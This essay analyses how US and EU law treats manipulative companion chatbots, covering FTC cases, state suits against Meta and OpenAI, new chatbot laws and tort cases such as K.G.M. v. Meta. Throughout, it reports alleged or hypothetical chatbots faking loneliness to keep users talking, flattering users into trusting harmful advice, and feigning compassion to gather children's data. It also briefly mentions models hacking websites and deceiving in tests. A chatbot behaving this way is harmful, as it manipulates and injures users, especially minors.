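| 3. User becomes depressed | As strong as in Case 1, whatever caused the depression | Strong, if the tactic is likely to make some users ill |
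| 4. User takes the wrong dose | Possible, especially if the company advertised the app as reliable | Possible, but the user could have checked the packet |

Case 1 depends largely on what "material" covers. The 1983 statement refers to people's conduct regarding a product as well as their choice of it, and staying in an app is conduct regarding a product. On that reading, the FTC already has the power that Article 3(3) of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would state explicitly. But most of the statement's examples concern selling, so the FTC would have to persuade a court to extend the test to someone who buys nothing. The FTC could use the company's own A/B tests to show that the messages change behaviour.

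Deception also covers a guilt trip only if it misleads people. If the app truthfully tells the user that they have left early every night this week, the FTC would have to rely on unfairness, which requires an injury.

In Case 3, the FTC could rely on evidence that the guilt trips were likely to make some users ill, as a European regulator could under the AI Act. The company would probably argue that the benefits of companionship outweigh this risk. But the FTC would be challenging the guilt trips, and a companion can relieve loneliness without them. A useful comparison is the wellness app that never used such tactics in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues.

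### Amazon Prime and the word "manipulative"

The FTC's case over Amazon's Prime subscription concerned dark patterns, interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Its *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleged that Amazon used "manipulative, coercive, or deceptive" designs to enrol millions of people without their knowledge. Before checkout, shoppers saw a prominent button that offered free delivery and also enrolled them in Prime. The link for declining was much less noticeable, and one version read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". To cancel, members had to get through a process that Amazon called Iliad, after Homer's epic about a long war.

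The complaint called the designs "manipulative", but none of its counts was for manipulation. One count alleged that charging people without their informed consent was unfair. The others relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law on subscriptions and similar offers that treat a customer's silence as agreement to pay. Companies that sell these online must disclose the terms, obtain express consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC can prove a breach of ROSCA by comparing the checkout pages with these requirements, without showing that the design subverted anyone's judgement.

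On 17 September 2025, a federal judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by collecting billing details before it disclosed all the important terms, according to the settlement order reproduced by OpenClassActions. Eight days later, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion. The FTC says this consisted of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people, or about $43 each on average. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that neither Amazon nor the executives involved admitted guilt. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, nevertheless spoke publicly of subscription traps "designed to manipulate consumers", and his predecessor, Lina Khan, had publicly called the tactics manipulative when the FTC first sued. The case itself, however, depended on disclosure and consent.

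The settlement did change the design. Amazon must now provide a clear button for declining Prime, and may not label it "No, I don't want Free Shipping". It must also make cancelling easy.

Someone trying to cancel Prime and someone saying goodbye to a companion app have both already decided to leave, and in both cases the company is delaying them. But the delay could cost the Prime member $14.99 a month, while the app user in Case 1 loses only time. ROSCA doesn't cover the app's delay because it only requires a simple way to stop a charge.

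The Amazon case also suggests that it can be hard to find out why a company chose a design. The FTC alleged that Amazon withheld important documents, and that investigators discovered this only after *Business Insider* published leaked material. An agency seeking a chatbot's reward signals and retention tests would depend on the company's cooperation in the same way.

### The FTC's questions to chatbot companies

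In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. It also asked how the companies develop characters and make money from engagement, so the answers could shed light on engagement optimisation. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct general studies and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

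The FTC's demands of October 2026 are part of a consumer protection investigation that began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI each received more than 50 pages of requests. The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

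This investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, and it has little to do with companions. But the request for marketing materials would suit a deception case, in which the FTC compares what a company told the public with what it knew.

### The states' settlement with Meta

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws and have done more than the FTC to challenge engagement-driven design in court. Their largest result so far is an August 2026 settlement with Meta. The states had accused the company of designing addictive products for children, and 51 attorneys general joined the settlement, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). The states also alleged deception.

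The settlement and a separate agreement with Texas could together cost Meta about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta must also make many changes to Facebook and Instagram, including to how young people use them. These changes may matter more than the money, because a company that only pays damages can keep the design that led to them.

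A settlement resolves allegations without establishing that they are true, so it leaves open whether a feed can break consumer protection law just by being hard to stop using. But it gives other companies a reason to expect similar claims, and the states soon brought some against OpenAI.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Kentucky was the first state to sue a chatbot company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). In its suit against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, Kentucky objects to the app's human-like design. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eleven days later OpenAI received a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable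 users* lists user engagement among the subjects of that investigation. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, is mainly about safety claims. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. According to PPC Land, the complaint cites LinkedIn advertisements that promised parents "always-on teen safety protections".

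Florida also alleges that ChatGPT causes behavioural addiction and cognitive harm. The complaint, quoted in EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), describes children addicted to a tool that "feigns human compassion" to collect their data. This is close to an allegation of manipulation, since Florida is accusing the company of using a false appearance of care to get data from children. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expected the suit to give other plaintiffs a model to follow.

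On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states coordinated their suits and share lawyers, but filed separately in their own courts (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. They say its non-profit status, a broken promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and age ratings that presented the app as suitable for children of 12 or 13 helped create a false impression of safety. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

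The complaints are mostly about conduct that causes or could cause physical harm, such as encouraging suicide, helping users plan violence and giving dangerous medical advice. Giving the wrong dose, as in Case 4, would clearly be conduct of this kind.

Manipulation is a secondary part of the states' case against OpenAI. The states cite some models' flattery and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises the argument as an abuse of trust. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced their delusions or gave them dangerous advice. The alleged conduct resembles undue influence, but the states' examples of the abuse are injuries, not extra time spent talking to ChatGPT.

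OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and it had built protections for different age groups, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. All these claims were still allegations in October. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed the Meta settlement and extended the states' scrutiny from social media to AI.

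### Why plead deception when the complaint is manipulation?

Deception is much easier for a state to prove than manipulation. The state can show that a safety claim was false by comparing the company's advertisements with its internal test results, and judges and juries are used to that kind of comparison. To prove that ChatGPT manipulates people, the state would have to define manipulation and explain why a sympathetic reply is manipulative rather than kind.

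A deception case also avoids most of the difficulty of proving causation. The FTC can presume that a company's express claims and its claims about safety are material to consumers, and it treats injury as likely when a claim is material. An unfairness case would require evidence that the product caused substantial injury or was likely to. That evidence is still thin for engagement optimisation, and the FTC does not ordinarily count emotional harm. Individual users who sue over an injury have to prove even more.

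Enforcers who bring deception claims in this way may be able to punish a company without having to say what is wrong with its design. If a company that promised parents a safe companion lost such a case, it could comply by withdrawing the promise while leaving the guilt trips in place. A rival that made no safety claims might not have to change anything. The Amazon and Meta settlements avoided this problem because the companies agreed to change their products, but an agency has less power to demand such changes if its legal claim concerns only an advertisement.

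The suits could address engagement optimisation more directly by treating companies' statements about it as safety claims. OpenAI has said publicly that it does not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks. If internal documents contradicted that, the statement could be deceptive, and a court would have to examine what the company actually optimised for.

An agency could also treat the chatbot's own words as the deceptive claim. The companion in Case 1 tells its users that it will be lonely, and the company benefits when they believe it. If this guilt trip were the violation, the company could not comply just by rewriting its advertisements. It would have to stop the app from claiming to be lonely, although the app could still use true messages to try to keep people talking.

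## What do the new rules for companion chatbots forbid?

Washington State has banned something very similar to the guilt trip in Case 1, but only for users under 18. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that twelve states had passed chatbot safety laws by July. The EU is also considering rules.

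Some of the new rules ban a technique regardless of its effect on the user, while others aim to prevent injury, usually suicide or self-harm. The EU's proposal targets emotional dependency, meaning reliance on a system for emotional support, which can develop without manipulation and before any injury.

### Banning the technique

Washington's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company that knows a user is a minor, or directs its chatbot at minors, must take "reasonable measures" against "manipulative engagement techniques", which cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists eight such techniques. One is "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete their account.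 Others include romantic role-play, encouraging children to keep things from their parents, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

If the user in Case 1 were fifteen and the company knew it, a regulator could rely on the transcripts and the company's failure to deal with them. It might also need evidence that such messages prolong the relationship, but it would not need evidence of illness or proof that anyone intended the guilt trips. Intent may matter for some other entries on the list, which cover praise or statements "designed" to have a certain effect. A company whose chatbot had learned from children's ratings to flatter them could argue that nobody designed the flattery.

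The original bill, the Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225*, required companies to prohibit these techniques outright. The "reasonable measures" wording is more lenient because a company that tests its chatbot and filters out guilt trips should not be liable for the occasional one it misses.

The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objects that the bill's terms are vague and asks for objective requirements that companies can test. This complaint is fair for "excessive praise" but much weaker for goodbyes, which De Freitas and colleagues classified reliably. Pincus, in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, objects instead that the list leaves out the most powerful technique, a chatbot calling itself "I".

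Individuals can sue under the act, as Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* confirms, but they must use the state's Consumer Protection Act, which generally allows private claims only for injury to business or property. Parents could therefore sue for money their child spent on virtual gifts for a companion, but a child who lost sleep or became depressed would need a different claim. So even where a law bans a manipulative technique itself, a person who sues over it may have to prove a particular kind of loss.

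New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a broader law on 28 October 2026, which also takes effect on 1 January. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. They include suggesting that the chatbot "experiences human emotions", making "emotional appeals" and flattering the user, and they are banned even if nobody intended them. A message saying that the app will be lonely would probably count as two of these features. Another feature on the list concerns engagement directly, but it covers only replies that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails, so tuning a chatbot to keep children talking is not unlawful in itself.

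Only the state attorney general can enforce the New York law, although the bill originally let individuals sue, according to BillTrack50. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation. If each message counted as a separate violation, 200 guilt-tripping messages could cost a company $5 million. The attorney general can also make a company give up its profits from a violation, which suits Case 1 better than compensation would.

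### Preventing an injury

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, is mainly about suicide and self-harm. Companies must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and keep sexually explicit material from them. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that SB 243, unlike the Washington and Oregon laws, does not restrict manipulative engagement techniques. A chatbot could therefore plead with a child to stay and still comply, as long as it gave the required break reminders.

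Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue. According to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*, they can seek an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. "Injury in fact", a term from the American rules on who may bring a case, means a real, personal harm. It doesn't have to be an illness or a financial loss, so a child's lost sleep might be enough. The family could then claim the fixed sum without having to put a monetary value on the lost sleep. But the violation must have caused the injury, so the family might have to show that the child would have gone to bed if the reminder had appeared.

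A second California bill, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (California Legislature, 2025), would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of harmful behaviour such as encouraging self-harm. A chatbot could fail this test without ever having behaved that way. Since people can provoke most chatbots into behaving badly, the bill might have kept children from using them at all, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

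On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which adds to SB 243 and which OpenAI supported. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could be liable. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum quoted by LaCasse, says the law also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour.

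A time limit is the least targeted response to Case 1. It keeps a chatbot from taking up a child's whole evening without anyone having to decide whether the chatbot manipulated the child, but it also cuts short conversations that were helping the child.

### Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, a regulation covering children's use of social media, games and AI. It is not yet law. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 would apply to AI companions and to general chatbots that minors can use. Companies would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they could not use what a child had said in earlier conversations unless safety required it.

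Companies would also have to assess these risks before release and monitor them afterwards, though micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. This exemption is strange, because dependency appears only after release and a small company can make a very absorbing companion.

Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, notes that the authorities that already supervise the AI Act would enforce the proposal's Article 14. The article's duties would apply unless the company had established that the user was over 18.

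The proposal's minimum ages apply to social media and video-sharing services, so a twelve-year-old who could not open a social media account might still confide in a chatbot. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of French children in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. Parents thought 26% of children this age used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but 40% of the children said they did.

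Covering general chatbots makes sense for the same reason. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* argues that general assistants also have the traits that foster dependency, and that British teenagers' use of AI as a confidant is a bigger issue than AI romance. A rule limited to apps sold as girlfriends or boyfriends would miss most of the conversations in which teenagers confide in AI.

| Rule | What it targets | Who is protected | State of mind required | Who can enforce it |
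|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2026 act | Technique | Minors | Knowing the user is a minor, or directing the chatbot at minors | Attorney general; individuals with a loss to business or property |
| New York, 2026 act | Mostly technique | Minors | No intent to manipulate | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | Mostly injury | All users, with extra duties for minors | Knowledge of age for the extra duties | Anyone with an "injury in fact" |
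| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposed) | Dependency | Minors | None; the dependency need only be likely | AI Act regulators |

### Should a chatbot remember a child?

Suppose a thirteen-year-old tells a companion chatbot on Monday that her friends have left her out, and on Tuesday it asks whether things are any better. She may feel that someone knows her, and the feeling grows as the chatbot learns more about her. Leaving also becomes harder, because she would have to tell another app, or a new friend, the whole story from the beginning. A system that remembers which children are lonely can also learn to treat them differently, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did with its most susceptible simulated users.

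Suppose that on Monday she says she has been thinking about suicide, and on Tuesday she asks an ordinary-sounding question about medicine. Unless the chatbot remembers Monday's conversation, it may answer without recognising the danger. Article 14 includes a safety exception for this reason.

A company could turn the exception into a loophole by keeping everything a child said in case it mattered later. A better design would separate the two uses of memory. The company could store a brief warning that the child had mentioned suicide, and make it available only to the part of the system that checks for danger. That safety check would still treat Tuesday's question with more care, but the companion could not use the warning to tell her that it had been thinking about her all day. The check could still miss a disclosure or misread a joke.

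New York's law seems to rule out even that design. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or other personal matters if the information comes from a previous session or is more than twelve hours old. The law makes no exception for safety, and a stored warning about suicide is information about the child's health. So a company would have to act during the conversation, for example by directing the child to a crisis service. That may be the right response anyway, but the chatbot still couldn't use the warning if the child came back the next day. The European version seems clearly better on this point.

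### Between manipulation and harm

Suppose a companion chatbot never pretends to be lonely, reminds a fourteen-year-old that it is software, gives him sensible advice and says good night when he does. But it is always available and never impatient, and after six months he takes every problem to it and no longer talks to his parents or friends about any of them. It is hard to find a manipulative message in the transcripts, and he has no illness. Neither a ban on manipulation nor a rule that required injury would cover this case, but Article 14 might, if the design simulates a relationship and was likely to have this effect.

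Roeingh gives a less innocent example, in which a companion chatbot remembers that a child was lonely, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. Each message might pass a check for harmful content, but the danger comes from hearing such messages every day for months. A rule about dependency lets a regulator look at the whole relationship.

For children, Article 14 would also cover simulated relationships that are likely to create dependency, without proof of further harm. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, by contrast, leave it unclear whether dependence is enough on its own.

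But manipulation can be wrong without causing dependency. A child who finds guilt trips irritating, stays two minutes to argue and then leaves is not becoming dependent. Washington's list covers guilt-tripping messages, whereas Article 14 might not. A rule about dependency also would not help with the wrong dose in Case 4, which could injure someone who had never used the app before.

### How could a company test for dependency?

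A company could begin by testing the chatbot's behaviour. Another AI model could play a lonely thirteen-year-old over thirty simulated evenings while testers count how often the companion claims to have missed the child, calls itself irreplaceable or discourages time with friends. This test is cheap and involves no children, but it cannot show how real children would react.

For that, the company would have to compare children who have a feature with similar children who don't. Heavy use proves little, since a child who talks to a companion for an hour a day may be able to stop whenever they like. The company would learn more by asking whether children have tried and failed to cut down, and whom they would tell about a bad day. It could switch off a suspect feature, such as messages saying "I missed you", for a random group of children, then ask these questions of them and of the children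 who kept it a few months later.

Such a test could be much smaller than one for depression. Suppose 7% of children without the feature had tried and failed to cut down, compared with 12% of those with it. By the rule of thumb used earlier for depression, detecting that difference would take about

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.07 \times 0.93}{0.05^2} \approx 420$$

children in each group, instead of 78,000. These percentages are invented, and a difference of one percentage point would require more than 10,000. Still, many companies have that many users.

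The company would then have to decide whether five extra children in every hundred is enough to make a feature "likely" to create dependency. Roeingh adds that the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently, so an average across all minors could hide a serious effect on the youngest.

Roeingh also worries that Article 14 does not expressly mention training, even though training can produce the behaviour the article targets. This gap may be smaller than it looks, because a company whose chatbot breaks the rule has to change whatever causes the behaviour, including the reward signal.

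Companies have an interest in finding their own products harmless, so California's new law requires an independent audit as well as a yearly risk assessment, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), although the audit reports are confidential. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) calls for independent verification in Europe too. In the US Congress, two House Democrats have proposed requiring developers to regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence (Whitford, 2026).

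### Does this condemn ordinary comfort?

People depend on friends, parents and therapists, and usually nobody thinks they need protection from this. If a teenager feels better after talking to a chatbot and comes back the next evening, that may simply mean it helped. IAPP's *A View from DC* observes that these bills in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness", which is an uncomfortable task for a legislature.

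This objection is strongest against New York's law. One of its twelve features is asking unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If a child writes that she has failed an exam and wants help with the resit, a chatbot that asks whether she is all right may be breaking the law. Another feature is implying a professional relationship with the user, which a program could do by calling itself a maths tutor. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that an earlier version would catch educational tools, and Gluck told LaCasse that it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Hochul said at the signing that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends, so the law's breadth seems partly deliberate.

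Article 14 restricts simulated relationships only if they are likely to create dependency, so a chatbot could still comfort a child. The restriction is narrower than Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, suggested when she said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

The term "emotional dependencies" could mean almost any reliance on a chatbot. A definition could limit it to cases where a child finds it hard to cut down when they want to, or where the chatbot is replacing the people they would otherwise turn to. This would allow comfort that helps a teenager get through a bad week and go back to their friends, while still covering a fourteen-year-old who has stopped confiding in anyone else.

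Ambrose (2026), in the ITIF report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, favours parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, so that children don't lose useful tools. This is a sensible reason to reject blanket bans. But waiting for documented harm as a general rule would leave children unprotected during studies that may take years, and stopping a chatbot from faking distress at bedtime doesn't take away a useful tool.

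### Why mostly minors?

Adults have a stronger claim than children to choose their own company. A widower may want a companion that remembers his wife's name and his stories about her, and a law against such memory would deprive him of something he values. Overriding a child's wishes is easier to justify because children are still developing the judgement that makes such choices their own. Politics also matters. Adam's Law is named after a teenager who died, and at the signing in New York, Hochul shared a letter from a mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot.

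These reasons justify treating adults differently from minors on memory and romance, which some adults want, but not on guilt trips. A chatbot's false claim to be lonely deceives adults too, and few would miss it. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report for the European consumer organisation, treats companions as a risk to all consumers, especially minors and vulnerable people. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, recommends regulating design features instead of content and leaving room for users' preferences. A law could follow both by banning chatbots from faking distress when any user says goodbye, while letting adults choose whether their companion remembers them.

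Some of the child protection laws may also protect adults. Adam's Law requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). New York likewise allows the twelve features only after a company has checked that the user is not a minor. A company that didn't check ages would have to stop making any of its users feel guilty for leaving, and one that did check could use this tactic only on adults who had proved their age. Washington's law may instead discourage companies from checking, because unless a company directs its chatbot at minors, the ban on manipulative techniques applies only if the company knows that a user is under 18.

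## What must an injured user prove in court?

Most of the new chatbot laws restrict companies' future conduct. Someone who has already fallen ill usually wants compensation, which in the United States normally means suing in tort and proving an injury. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first such case about addictive design, *K.G.M. v. Meta*. It concerned social media, not chatbots, but the jurors had to answer written questions in a fixed order, so it is unusually clear what the plaintiff had to prove.

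### A test case against Instagram and YouTube

K.G.M., or Kaley, was 20 at the time of trial. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). She testified that she withdrew from friends and family and ran to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had. She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

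Her lawyers blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. They also showed the jury internal documents from Meta. In one, the company had found that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13.

Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, replied that her troubles had other causes. Her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor.

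### Seven questions for the jury

The jury received a separate form for each company. Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta contains seven questions, in substance:

1. Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing K.G.M.'s harm?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
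4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise the danger?
5. Did it fail to warn adequately?
6. Would a reasonable company in its position have given a warning or safety instructions?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing the harm?

The jury answered yes to all seven questions. The first two cover negligent design and the other five cover failure to warn. Either claim alone would have been enough for damages.

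*Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) quotes an instruction that the jury could not hold a company liable for recommending other people's content to K.G.M. The instruction followed from Section 230, the federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what users post. So the verdict does not establish that it is negligent to rank posts by predicted engagement, the best-known way of optimising a feed for engagement.

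The first question on the verdict form is about negligence, which can include failing to look for a tactic that nobody chose. The form doesn't mention products or defects, although Michigan Public described the verdict as the first in which a jury treated social media apps as defective products.

For the third question, it was enough that Meta should have known about the danger, even if it did not. A company therefore can't protect itself by avoiding research into its own product. But it is harder to show that a company should have known about a danger that scientists have not established either.

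The fourth question comes closest to addressing covertness, but it concerns whether the danger was hidden, not whether the influence was. A teenager may know that autoplay is there to keep her watching and still not realise that it could contribute to depression. The jury would then answer yes, even though the influence was open. In Case 1, the user does not know why the app claims to be lonely, but if its messages are not dangerous, the jury would answer no to the third question and never reach the fourth.

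None of the questions is about manipulation or whether Instagram bypassed K.G.M.'s judgement. She did not need to prove either to win, and proving both would not have been enough without also proving harm.

The remaining questions concern warnings, which protect users only weakly against influence that still works on people who understand it. A warning at sign-up could have protected a six-year-old only through her parents. The design claim therefore matters, because a company that gives a good warning can still be liable for an unreasonably dangerous design.

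### The award and the appeal

On the court's second *Verdict Form*, the jury set K.G.M.'s damages at $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It also found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". K.G.M. had to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for the rest of her case. The finding allowed the jury to add $3 million in punitive damages, bringing the totals to $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for YouTube's owner, Google.

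The jury answered a single question covering malice, oppression and fraud, so its answer does not show that it found fraud. Judge Carolyn Kuhl later upheld the punitive award against Meta because she found substantial evidence of "willful and conscious disregard" for the rights and safety of minors, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from K.G.M.'s side. A company can meet that standard without intending harm or deceiving anyone.

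The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reports that the jurors voted 10–2 on negligence and harm and 9–3 on damages. California requires nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case, so one more dissenter would have left the damages undecided.

Meta asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the evidence had repeatedly tied K.G.M.'s problems to what she viewed and not to features like autoplay (KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*). Judge Kuhl refused on 9 June 2026, finding substantial evidence that the design had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Her ruling means only that a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict.

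Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, with their arguments to follow, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). No ruling had been publicly reported by early December. The Los Angeles cases have not produced a second verdict. A second plaintiff dropped his remaining claims in July, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that settlements ended the next trial during jury selection in November.

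### Is a chatbot a product?

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first wrongful death suit against a chatbot company. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida. According to her complaint, he had spent months in emotional and sexual conversations with characters on Character.AI, withdrawn from his usual life and become dependent on the app. She alleged that a character he loved had urged him to come home to it in their last exchange.

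In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She ruled that the app was a product for Garcia's product liability claims, but only where those claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas or expressions in it. She reasoned that harmful conversations could still support such a claim if the alleged design defects had made them possible. The ruling matters because strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, applies only to products.

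In the preliminary ruling, the judge assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

The largest group of chatbot suits is now in California. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine blame ChatGPT for his suicide at 16. Seven more suits followed on one day in November. In February, San Francisco County Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought twelve cases together so that one judge could handle their shared questions. OpenAI supported the move and the Raine family opposed it. More suits have followed, including three in October that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced on behalf of the plaintiffs. None of the cases appears to have reached a verdict.

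Five of the first eight suits concern deaths. The other three concern adults who say ChatGPT caused a delusional disorder, in some cases with suicidal thoughts. All eight involve GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025, the month OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering update. These are still allegations. In the Raine case, OpenAI argues that Raine misused ChatGPT, which it says repeatedly directed him to seek help.

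### How influence becomes a defect

The plaintiffs' lawyers say OpenAI designed ChatGPT in ways that fostered psychological dependency. They list a memory that stored intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, flattery, constant availability and "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement". Some of these features are manipulative under certain definitions, and although constant availability is not, a jury could still consider it part of a dangerous design.

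To prove that such a feature is a defect, a plaintiff has to connect it to a risk of injury. California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A safer alternative is strong evidence under the second test, and a plaintiff could point to Flourish, the audited app that used no manipulative farewells.

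A famous formula for negligence, from the American judge Learned Hand, makes the role of injury clearer. A company is careless if it fails to take a precaution for which

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of taking the precaution, $P$ is the probability of injury without it, and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose that removing guilt trips would cost a company the $3 a year it earns from each user's extra time. If the guilt trips give each user an extra 1 in 500 chance of a depression that a court would value at $50,000, the expected loss is $100 per user, and keeping them is plainly negligent. If they make nobody ill, the expected loss is zero. Keeping them is then not negligent, however manipulative they are and however cheap they would be to remove.

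This also helps answer the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, whom Calvert quotes. Like ITIF, Chemerinsky compares addictive design to the way books and television hold people's attention, but a design claim requires more than proof that a product holds attention. A novelist would be liable for a cliffhanger only if a reasonable person would have foreseen that it would injure readers and would have left it out, which is hard to imagine.

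### A substantial factor

Causation is usually the hardest part of these cases. Under California's standard jury instructions, the product must have been a substantial factor in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would think it contributed and its role was more than remote or trivial. It can be one cause among several, but it does not count if the same harm would have happened without it. American University (2026) overstates this test when it says the question in K.G.M.'s case was whether the product was a "major contributing factor".

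This is why K.G.M. could win despite the evidence of abuse at home. In American law, a company generally cannot escape liability by showing that a healthier teenager would have been unaffected. If the plaintiff was already ill, the company pays only for making the illness worse. Earlier abuse therefore does not have to be a rival explanation for the harm, because it may explain why the plaintiff was especially vulnerable to the design.

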